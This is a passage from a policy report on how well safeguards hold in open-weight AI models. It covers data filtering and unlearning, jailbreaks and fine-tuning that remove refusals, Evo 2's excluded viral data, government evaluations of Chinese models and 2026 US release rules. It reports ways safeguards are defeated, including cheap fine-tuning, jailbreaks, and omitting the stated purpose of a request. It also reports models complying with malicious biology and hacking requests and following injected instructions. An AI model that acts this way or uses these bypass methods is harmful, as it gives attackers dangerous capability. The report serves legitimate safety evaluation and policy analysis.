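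O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a filtered model can still use dangerous knowledge when someone supplies it, for instance through a search tool. This is a realistic concern because OpenAI trained its attack version of gpt-oss to search the web, although O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with the same search tool could find the text without the model. Adding a second safeguard after training helped with supplied text, but no combination they tried withstood both supplied text and fine-tuning. They also acknowledge that their models were small and weak by 2025 standards, and that they tested them only with multiple-choice questions.

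Casper and colleagues note that developers often omit from their model cards how much data they filtered, which makes it hard to compare these results exactly with OpenAI's less encouraging ones for gpt-oss.

### Stronger methods in 2026

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later tried to remove knowledge more precisely by filtering individual words and phrases, instead of whole documents, from the training data. Their models, of up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous biological skills, so the researchers removed medical knowledge as a stand-in and tried to keep the rest of biology. The largest filtered model was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents only reduced performance to that of an unfiltered model trained with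 about one-thirtieth of the computing.

Resistance to fine-tuning improved by much less. Restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much text as it did after "unlearning", a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. The figure for document filtering was only 1.5 times. Larger models also regained the knowledge with a smaller share of their original training, which suggests the protection may be weaker in models the size of gpt-oss.

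*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a different approach, which confines biology knowledge to one part of the model during training so that the developer can delete that part. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed more biology knowledge than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge. A developer could publish the reduced version and keep the complete one for trusted users.

The largest gain in resistance came in November 2026. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents, then periodically trained the model to get worse at predicting some of them while ordinary training continued. They measured how much medical text an attacker needed to restore each model to the level of an unfiltered one.

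| Method | 113 million parameters | 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Word-level filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

At the larger size, suppression required 20 times as much text as filtering alone, and its advantage grew with model size. But every method in the table failed quickly. The 2.09 million tokens are roughly the length of 15 long books, or 0.01% of the text originally used to train the model. Glarou and Jaggi say that these amounts are small and that their results may not extend to larger models or to truly hazardous knowledge.

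Document filtering failed in this test after 0.1 million tokens, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 300 million. The two studies used different models, subjects and definitions of recovery, so the figures do not contradict each other, but either figure alone is weak evidence of how well filtering works in general. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation in the field. It offers a common set of nine attacks and tests them on 21 open-weight models.

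Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the test more directly in October 2026, using the *Deep Ignorance* models themselves, in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. A model can have mathematically equivalent versions that give identical answers but learn at different speeds. In a short fine-tuning run, the unfiltered model reached 68.9% accuracy on the training questions, the filtered model 58.5%, and an equivalent version of the filtered model 69.3%. The researchers could also slow the unfiltered model's learning until it seemed more resistant than the filtered one.

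They conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance of its own, which is slightly more than their evidence supports. On questions the models had not trained on, the faster filtered version still scored lower than the unfiltered model, 54% to 60%, although the margins of error are wide. The runs also lasted only 293 steps, compared with the original 10,000. The experiment does establish that a developer cannot prove a model safe by showing that it learned slowly under one attack.

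Cost may be the more useful measure. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing, assuming the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model. They found similarly low costs for protein models and call the protection of open-weight models an unsolved problem. Data could be a greater obstacle than computing. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of more than $200,000 for creating the harmless research dataset and tests they used, and they expect truly dangerous material to be harder to assemble.

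The expense of retraining a model would stop most novices from doing it themselves, but they could still download one that a better-funded group had retrained and published.

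## Other open releases by US developers in 2025 and how officials received them

Several American developers besides OpenAI published language model weights in 2025, including Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and Ai2, a nonprofit research institute in Seattle. The table compares what is known about their biological and chemical testing and their reasons for releasing the models. The fourth column covers the kind of fine-tuning an attacker might do, not the ordinary fine-tuning that turns a raw model into a chatbot.

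| Release | Date in 2025 | Biological or chemical testing | Attacker-style fine-tuning tested | Reason given for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (Google) | March 12 | Questions on hazardous knowledge; "low" risk, no scores | None found | Make useful AI accessible on ordinary hardware |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | April 5 | Expert-designed tests; no results | None found | Let the world benefit from the technology |
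| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | August 5 | Several tests, with scores | Yes | Spread AI's benefits, for example in health care |
| Grok 2.5 (xAI) | August 23 | None found for this model | None found | None found |
| OLMo 3 (Ai2) | November 20 | Not established | Not established | Let researchers study and change every stage of training |
| Nemotron (Nvidia) | Several models, March to December | Not established | Not established | Help developers build AI agents |

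Of Google, Meta, xAI and OpenAI, only OpenAI reported testing a version of its model it had fine-tuned as an attacker might. The other three differed in how much they tested and how much of their results they published.

### What Google, Meta and xAI tested

Gemma 3 came in four sizes, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and Google designed all of them to run on a single chip. Farabet and Warkentin (2025) explain in *Introducing Gemma 3* that Google tests more capable models more intensively and often uses tests of a stronger model to judge a weaker one. Gemma 3 was better at science and mathematics than earlier versions, so the company also tested whether people could misuse it to create harmful substances. It found a low level of risk. The tests were multiple-choice questions about biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, with a separate set on chemical ones.

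Multiple-choice questions are most useful for ruling a model out as a threat, since a model that lacks the basic knowledge is unlikely to be much help with a weapon. The larger gap in Google's testing is that it reported results only for Gemma 3 as released. Google knew that many users would modify the model, because by its own count developers had already made more than 60,000 variants of Gemma models.

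Google also argued that Gemma 3 would have a negligible effect on overall risk because larger and more powerful open models were already available. OpenAI used the same marginal-risk reasoning for gpt-oss five months later. Google did not publish a biological comparison with those models, but the claim is plausible because DeepSeek's R1, a far larger model, had come out two months before Gemma 3.

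Llama 4 was a bigger release, with two models, Scout and Maverick, of 109 billion and 400 billion parameters. In the model card, Meta (2025) reports that it used expert-designed tests to assess whether Llama 4 could "meaningfully increase the capabilities of malicious actors" to plan or carry out chemical and biological attacks. It also had people try to draw out answers that broke its content policies. Meta does not give the results of either exercise, but it does conclude that the models do not create a risk of plausibly enabling a catastrophe through cyberattacks.

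The missing result may have been reassuring, since a company that found serious uplift would have had good reason not to publish the weights. But outsiders had no way to check. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reviewed the leading developers' testing and noted that Meta gave minimal detail and no numbers for its tests on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons.

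The Grok 2.5 release came with even less safety information. xAI had trained the model and used it in its own products in 2024, and Musk called it the company's best model of that year. xAI's *Grok 2* page on Hugging Face contains nothing on safety and covers only the license and how to download and run the weights, which take up about 500 gigabytes and need eight data-center chips. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry likewise describes the model card as containing only usage information.

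According to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*, Grok 2's license makes research and non-commercial use free but bars users from training other large AI models with it. This restriction protects xAI from competitors but, like Llama's license, does little against misuse.

xAI did have a policy on biological weapons, which it had updated on August 20, three days before Musk announced the release. In its *Risk Management Framework*, xAI (2025) acknowledges that advanced models without safeguards could make it easier for people to develop CBRN weapons. The company identified five steps toward a biological or chemical weapon at which its models should not give substantial help. AI filters watch users' conversations for those topics and block the answer. xAI's standard for deploying a system was that it should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test.

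Almost none of the safeguards in xAI's policy work for published weights. Someone who downloads Grok 2.5 does not get the filters, and xAI's emergency plans to revoke accounts or shut the system down would not affect that person's copy. The 1-in-20 standard measures refusals, which further training can remove, as OpenAI had just done with gpt-oss. The policy covers the "release" of models in general but has no separate rule for open weights.

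xAI could have made a reasonable case that a year-old model added little to what was already available. It did not make that case in the policy or the card. Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, presented the release as part of a contest with Chinese developers, and Musk promised to open the newer Grok 3 in about six months.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a safety policy for their most advanced models by December 2025. Nvidia is on the list, along with Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, but Ai2 is not. Such a policy matters less for a small research model than for one near the frontier. Ai2's purpose also makes it hard to keep training secret, since it publishes the data and intermediate versions of its models along with the final weights so that other researchers can trace how a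 model acquired an ability.

### Meta's rule against release and its change of tone

Meta had a clearer rule on paper than its Llama 4 card suggests. Two months before the release, in version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework*, Meta (2025) set three levels of risk for its most advanced models:

- **Moderate:** the model would not give significant uplift toward a threat scenario, and Meta may release it.
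- **High:** the model gives significant uplift toward a scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out. Meta does not release it.
- **Critical:** the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a scenario, and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Meta stops development.

One of the scenarios was a small group with low or moderate skills gaining the ability to do complex biological work. A model that gave such a group significant uplift would therefore have stayed inside the company. This limit came six months before OpenAI published its reasoning on gpt-oss, and as written it was stricter than OpenAI's rule, which allows a High capability model to be deployed with sufficient safeguards.

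The rule left much to Meta's judgment. Meta set no score for "significant uplift", because it considered the science of evaluation too immature, and left the final decision to senior managers. It also counted only "net new" outcomes, which people could not already achieve with existing tools and resources. If those resources include other companies' open models, each new release by a rival makes the test easier for Meta's models to pass. Meta said its tests would account for how others might enhance a model, but it did not report fine-tuning Llama 4 to check this.

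In *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter dated July 30, 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The letter came a week after the AI Action Plan and attracted attention because Meta had been the most prominent American defender of open models.

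Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to*, read the letter as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. Zuckerberg played this down on an earnings call the same day but acknowledged that there could be a shift, according to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* The letter does not mention biological weapons or specify a level of ability at which Meta would withhold a model. Safety was probably not the only consideration. Llama 4 had disappointed many developers, and a company spending heavily to catch up has a commercial reason to keep its best work private.

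Meta later replaced its "do not release" rule for High-risk models. The second version of its policy, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, allows Meta to deploy such a model if it can show that its safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

This change relaxes the policy for closed models and brings Meta close to OpenAI's position, but the new version is in some ways stricter on open weights. Before publishing a model's weights, Meta must train the model further in the relevant subject to estimate the most an attacker could get out of it. Meta must also assess its safeguards against people who can retrain the model. No developer has yet shown that a large model's safeguards survive retraining by an attacker, so a High-risk model should fail this test if Meta applies the policy as written.

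Meta also changed its definition of a "net new" outcome. It now compares what people can do with a model to what they could do using existing resources "without access to general-purpose AI". A rival's open model therefore no longer counts as part of the baseline, which deals with much of the problem of small increases in capability adding up across releases.

The policy's example of an acceptable result is based on refusals, so it is of little use for assessing an open release. On a test of questions relevant to biological weapons, Meta would accept a system that gave safe answers at least 80% of the time normally and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of attacks. Meta may demand more from a riskier model.

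In August 2026 Meta returned to releasing open-weight models with Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer. Mark Zuckerberg argued that advanced AI would lead to worse outcomes for most people if a few companies or governments controlled it (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, replied that Meta had no grounds for thinking anyone could control systems much more capable than people, and called for a pause. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future supported open-source AI but thought Meta would be the only winner if everyone used its models.

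Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta also planned to open a version of its larger Muse Spark 1.2 model, and that an independent board would approve the safety criteria for releases and check each release against them. If the board is independent in practice, this would address part of METR's complaint about OpenAI, which had not disclosed its thresholds.

### Evo 2 and the viruses its makers left out

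The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization in California, developed the biological model Evo 2 with Nvidia and several universities. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from across the tree of life, including bacteria, plants and animals.

Evo 2 predicts the next letter of DNA, much as a chatbot predicts the next piece of text. If it assigns a sequence a very low probability, evolution may have weeded out sequences of that kind. Researchers can therefore use Evo 2 to estimate whether a mutation is harmful, without training it on that gene first. It did this well for BRCA1, a human gene in which some mutations greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. Evo 2 can also write new sequences, which scientists must make and test in a laboratory. Arc published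 the training data and code as well as the weights.

The developers left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data to make the model less useful to someone who wanted to design or alter a dangerous virus. Eukaryotes are organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals, plants and fungi. The data still included viruses that infect only bacteria. When the team tested the model on the excluded viruses, it predicted their sequences poorly, and its estimates of how mutations would affect their proteins were close to guesses.

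O'Brien and colleagues tried the same strategy with language models in *Deep Ignorance*. Two groups examined how well it holds in Evo 2 after further training. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) found that training the smaller version of Evo 2 on some of the missing material made it better at predicting related sequences it had not seen. On one harder task, involving a virus absent from the added data, the retrained model scored about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

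Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*. They found that fine-tuning could quickly restore the excluded knowledge in some cases, and that the original model may already contain some useful signals about viruses even though its direct predictions are poor. If so, removing viruses from the training data hid part of the ability instead of preventing it, presumably because viral genes follow some of the same rules as the genes of other organisms. Similarly, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues later found in work on protein models that reversing a data filter takes few resources.

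The danger from these restored scores is probably small at present. A score of 0.6 is only slightly better than guessing, which is too unreliable for choosing a sequence. Predicting a property of a known virus is also much easier than designing a new virus that works, and a designer would still have to build and test it. Specialists who could do that work already have access to published laboratory data and other software, so the added risk may be even smaller.

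The studies raise more concern about data exclusion as a safeguard than about the current model. It was the main protection Arc could build into weights it planned to release, and further training partly overcame it. A stronger successor with the same protection could start from a higher level of ability. Neither study measured whether a person could do anything more dangerous with the retrained model, which would settle how much the exclusion matters.

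### How officials responded

Officials mostly treated the American releases as part of the competition to lead in AI. When Meta released Llama 4, David Sacks of the White House wrote on X that the United States had to win in open source to win the AI race, and that Llama 4 had put it back in the lead. Four days after the release of gpt-oss, he wrote that China had gone "all-in" on open source and that he would like to see more American companies compete there, as OpenAI had just done. He also gave Meta credit.

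In a longer post in August, Sacks argued that predictions of AI doom had been wrong, because several companies had models of similar ability and none was pulling ahead of the others. He expected open models to offer most of the capability of the best closed ones at a fraction of the price. He did not cite OpenAI's biological tests, which would have supported his case as the most detailed public evidence that an American open model was safe to release. But OpenAI's researchers also expected that later open models might cross the threshold that gpt-oss had not, which was awkward for the administration.

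Federal agencies supported open models by funding their development and making them easier for the government to use. On August 14, 2025, the National Science Foundation announced $75 million for a project led by Ai2 to build open models for scientific research, and Nvidia contributed another $77 million. In September, the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, made it easier for agencies to use Meta's Llama models. Because the models were free, it did not need to negotiate a price and focused on checking that they met federal requirements. The check came months after Meta had published the weights, and it covered the models' suitability for government work but not what an attacker could do with them.

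None of the four companies' documents on these releases names a federal agency that tested the model beforehand. For gpt-oss, OpenAI lists three outside reviewers: METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Meta mentions subject-matter experts without naming them.

Of these companies, xAI came closest to federal involvement. It developed its list of restricted steps with NIST, SecureBio, the research organization RAND and EBRC, a biological engineering consortium. xAI describes their role as helping it decide which topics to block, not as testing Grok 2.5. The collaboration shows that NIST had relevant expertise and was willing to share it with a developer.

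In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the biological safeguards on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Because both products were closed, OpenAI could still fix the problems the testers found.

gpt-oss came out too soon after the Action Plan for the plan's call for CAISI evaluations to have produced a new testing program. That excuse was weaker for OLMo 3 in November and the last Nemotron models in December. CAISI did run gpt-oss that September, after the public release, as an American reference model in its evaluation of DeepSeek.

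## What government evaluators measured in open-weight models, September 2025 to July 2026

CAISI published five evaluations of open-weight models between September 2025 and July 2026, starting with DeepSeek. All five covered Chinese models, which the AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study, and included American open-weight models only for comparison. Only the assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, reports a biological test. That test measured whether the model would answer sensitive questions but did not check whether its answers were correct.

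| Model | Published | Domains | Main result | Test of biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 30, 2025 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, cost, security, political content | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | None named in the findings |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 12, 2025 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, political content | Modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 | None reported |
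| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 1, 2026 | Cyber, software, natural sciences, abstract reasoning, mathematics, cost | About 8 months behind the US frontier | None reported |
| GLM-5.2 | July 17, 2026 | Cyber, software, science, mathematics, agent security, safeguards | General ability similar to GPT-5.2 | Willingness to answer, and detail |
| Kimi K3 (with the UK) | July 23, 2026 | Cyber | Averaged 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack | None reported |

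### DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

In the first evaluation, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost all of them, and one American model performed at a similar level to V3.1 but cost 35% less on average. DeepSeek's models were also less secure. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.

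The test closest to biological misuse used jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI's summary does not break these requests down by subject or mention a biology test. The benchmarks that CAISI's later reports attribute to the full DeepSeek report cover hacking, software engineering, and general science and knowledge. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the evaluators cautioned that their findings were preliminary and limited to the domains tested.

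The jailbreak result matters more for people who use DeepSeek's models as released than for a determined attacker, who could remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

CAISI also measured political content, as the Action Plan had asked. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the evaluation showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* reported that Representative Darin LaHood hoped the evaluation would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Such a ban might protect government data, but it would not affect what a private person could do with the weights.

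CAISI also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. It found that the model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7% in English. The model beat gpt-oss on seven of the eight ability benchmarks, losing only on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. But in its first month, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads from Hugging Face as gpt-oss had in the same period.

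These results are relevant to the competitive argument for American open models because they cover quality, price, political content and adoption. They also show that by the end of 2025 a Chinese open model was generally stronger than gpt-oss, but not whether it was stronger in biology. A developer would need to know that to estimate the marginal biological risk of its next release.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3

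By 2026 CAISI was estimating how many months Chinese models lagged behind American ones. For its estimate of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag, CAISI (2026) used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to assign each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty. On CAISI's published scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by about 10, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%.

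In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. V4 Pro's closest match among leading American models was GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with models only two months old, but CAISI's estimate is more reliable because CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and included private ones.

The average hides large differences between subjects. V4 Pro solved 32% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, against 71% for GPT-5.5. The scores were much closer on two sets of science questions, at 74% against 79% on one and 90% against 96% on the other. Scores near the top of a test leave little room for a gap, but a single estimate of the lag could still be wrong for any particular subject. Natural sciences counted for a fifth of the total score, and biology was part of that fifth.

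CAISI assessed Kimi K3 jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Moonshot launched the model on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) came out on July 23. It is the only one of the five that appeared before the weights were due, so only it could in principle have informed the decision to publish them.

The evaluators ran only some cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and it completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, against a network with no active defenders.

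The assessment makes no recommendation about the weights, and neither government could have given Moonshot orders. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Still, the episode shows that evaluators can test a model and publish results within a week of its launch. An American developer could offer its models for testing on the same schedule, and evaluators could add biology to the tests.

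### What the GLM-5.2 biology test measured

Z.ai publicly released the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17. It judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports its biology test in the section on safeguards. CAISI wrote a private set of sensitive biological questions and put them to the models with and without public jailbreaks. AI graders recorded how often each model fully complied and the percentage of relevant keywords in each answer, using a list specific to the question.

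GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models in the test. It complied much more often than the American models, and its answers contained more relevant detail than theirs. CAISI described it as moderately robust to jailbreaks because they often made its answers less detailed.

CAISI states that the benchmark "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy", so an answer that used the right vocabulary but gave the wrong advice could score as high as a correct one. In the 2025 laboratory trial, for example, the models' wrong advice on one step hindered the participants, but it would have looked dangerous on a test of compliance and detail.

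The other limit is that CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals removed. It calls its safeguard results a lower bound because they measure only what a person can obtain through prompts. CAISI tested the American models with the filters that the public encounters. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with only the refusals that Z.ai had trained into it, because that is all a person who downloads the weights receives. This is a fair comparison of what ordinary users of each model will get.

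OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss had a different purpose, and the two differ in almost every part of their design.

| | CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 | OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will the model answer, and in how much detail? | How much biological ability could an attacker get from it? |
| Version | Trained refusals in place | Refusals removed, browsing and biology training added |
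| Method of attack | Public jailbreaks | Fine-tuning |
| Grading for accuracy | No | Yes, with expert scores for comparison |
| Timing | After release | Before release |
| Threshold | None | High capability |

As with gpt-oss, even a perfect refusal score for GLM-5.2 would not have shown what the model could do after a few hours of fine-tuning.

When CAISI measured ability in hacking, software, science and mathematics, it used versions of the closed American models with their external filters switched off, to find the most they could do. It did not publish an equivalent measurement for biological misuse. It may have made one and kept it private, which would be defensible, since an attacker could use a public ranking to find the most useful model. But CAISI could have reported whether a model crossed some level of concern without giving its score.

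### SaferAI's test of the same model

The nonprofit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2 on tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, the model refused none of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many of the hacking tasks that SaferAI could not finish that benchmark. This comparison covers only hacking, so it does not show whether closed models also refused the biology tasks.

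SaferAI's result seems to conflict with CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 declined some sensitive biology questions, but the difference probably comes from the kind of request. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to develop an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) when the task did not mention a malicious purpose. Dual-use biology tasks also have legitimate purposes, so a model trained to refuse obviously malicious requests could easily answer them. If so, someone could avoid GLM-5.2's refusals by leaving out the reason for asking, without a jailbreak or fine-tuning.

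SaferAI's Henry Papadatos concluded that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued that openness also helps defenders, and his company had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach. That argument is stronger for hacking than for biology, because a company can fix a software flaw in days once a model finds it, while a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute even when scientists have identified the pathogen.

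### How far behind open models are

Published estimates of the lag between open and closed models are fairly close. In November 2025, an update to the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged by about eight months. CAISI later judged GLM-5.2's general ability to be similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, a gap of about six months.

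For cyber ability alone, the gap looks narrower. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 performed about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months before it. UK AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models because it did not try to maximize their performance.

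The gap in cyber ability did not obviously keep shrinking. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on an index from the research group Epoch AI. CAISI's September 17 assessment of GLM-5.3 was again about its cyber abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. These researchers work at Anthropic, which sells competing closed models.

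OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology in July 2025, followed by GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.2 in December. If open models' biological ability had kept pace with their general ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have been near the level of concern by April 2026, and GLM-5.2 would have passed it by June. Anyone could then have downloaded a model about as capable as one that OpenAI would offer only with monitoring and filters.

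This is probably roughly what happened, but a model's general ability is an unreliable guide to its ability in biology, as CAISI's and OpenAI's scores for the same two models show. On the science questions in GPQA, CAISI recorded 81.3% for DeepSeek R1-0528 and 71.2% for gpt-oss. On TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's test of laboratory troubleshooting, gpt-oss scored higher, even before OpenAI removed gpt-oss's refusals. The two organizations ran the models differently, and this is only one pair of models.

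OpenAI's classification is uncertain evidence too. Treating a system as High is a decision to apply safeguards and does not prove that the system gives novices as much help as the High level describes. Some of ChatGPT Agent's usefulness came from browsing and other tools that a downloaded model lacks until someone adds them.

The cyber figures are even weaker evidence about biology. UK AISI warns that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from them. Its estimates for GLM-5.2 differed by almost three months between two kinds of hacking test, so an estimate for biology could easily differ too. A computer can check at once whether an attack on software has worked, which makes hacking well suited to reinforcement learning. Nobody can check laboratory advice that quickly, so developers trying to catch up may find biology harder. But much biological knowledge is in published papers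 that every developer can use, so the lag may be shorter on written questions.

### Direct evidence on biology

SecureBio's tests of gpt-oss are one direct measurement of the lag. On short questions, the fine-tuned model roughly matched o3, which OpenAI had released about four months before gpt-oss, but it was weaker at troubleshooting. O3 was a demanding comparison. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that it outscored 94% of expert virologists on Virology Capabilities Test questions in their own specialties.

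SaferAI has the most direct finding on the models of 2026. It put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on its cyber and biology tasks. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with the biological filters off before its April 2026 release, and found that it scored above human experts on every test of expert-level knowledge. A model a few months behind GPT-5.5 could well score above the experts too. SecureBio's results were less conclusive on tasks that a model carries out over many steps, which are closer to what a novice would need.

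SecureBio also maintains a public dashboard of biology scores for models from nine companies. It has more than a dozen measures going back over three years, which makes comparisons over time much easier. The scores confirm that the leading models now outscore experts on these tests. However, an open-weight model's score is not a worst-case result unless someone fine-tuned the model before it was tested.

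The lag may also matter less if the leading closed models improve more slowly. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI's newest model showed mixed changes from earlier ones and no distinct step up in biological ability. Some of the benchmarks may be too easy to distinguish the best models from one another. But if closed models are improving more slowly in biology, open models can catch up without improving faster than before.

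Developers of open models can miss this kind of catching up when they compare their models with one another's. In November 2026 Reflection concluded in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that Beam's chemistry knowledge was comparable to that of other open-weight models and did not go beyond general public science. It also considered the practical barriers to making a weapon and how widely available similar abilities already were. Much of that reasoning depends on the other open models being safe enough, which CAISI's evaluations had not established for chemistry or biology.

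CAISI could have removed GLM-5.2's refusals and tested it without asking Z.ai, because it already had the weights on its own servers. Testing a closed model without safeguards requires the developer's help. OpenAI provided this for GPT-6.2 Astra by giving SecureBio an unreleased version with no biological safeguards, either in the model or around it.

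## Release rules in 2026: the exemption for US open models, bills and state laws

In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered a voluntary system for giving the government early access to the most capable AI models. Early access is especially useful for open-weight models, because officials can influence an open release only before it happens. But in August officials told companies that open-weight models would be exempt, according to people familiar with White House briefings. Although the June order is public, the framework that contains the exemption is not, so almost everything known about it comes from unnamed sources.

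### The June order and its cyber threshold

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days for two tasks. The first was to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet that threshold.

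The second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company could ask the government whether its model was covered, and give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the company and the government would choose together. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

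The order does not mention biology. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, has only a consulting role, and the Department of Health and Human Services has none. A section on crime directs the attorney general to prioritize the laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud, but does not list the federal law against biological weapons. The White House's official summary, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also presents the order as a cybersecurity measure.

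The order would therefore not cover a model that gave excellent advice on growing a virus but had only ordinary hacking ability. A model among the best at hacking will often be strong in biology too, and the order does not prevent officials from testing a covered model's biology skills once they have access. But the model would be covered because of its hacking ability, and the two abilities do not always improve together.

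The order does not mention open weights either. Its definition of a covered model depends only on cyber ability, so an open model above the threshold would have qualified. The order also states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory permit for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models.

### The directive against two closed models

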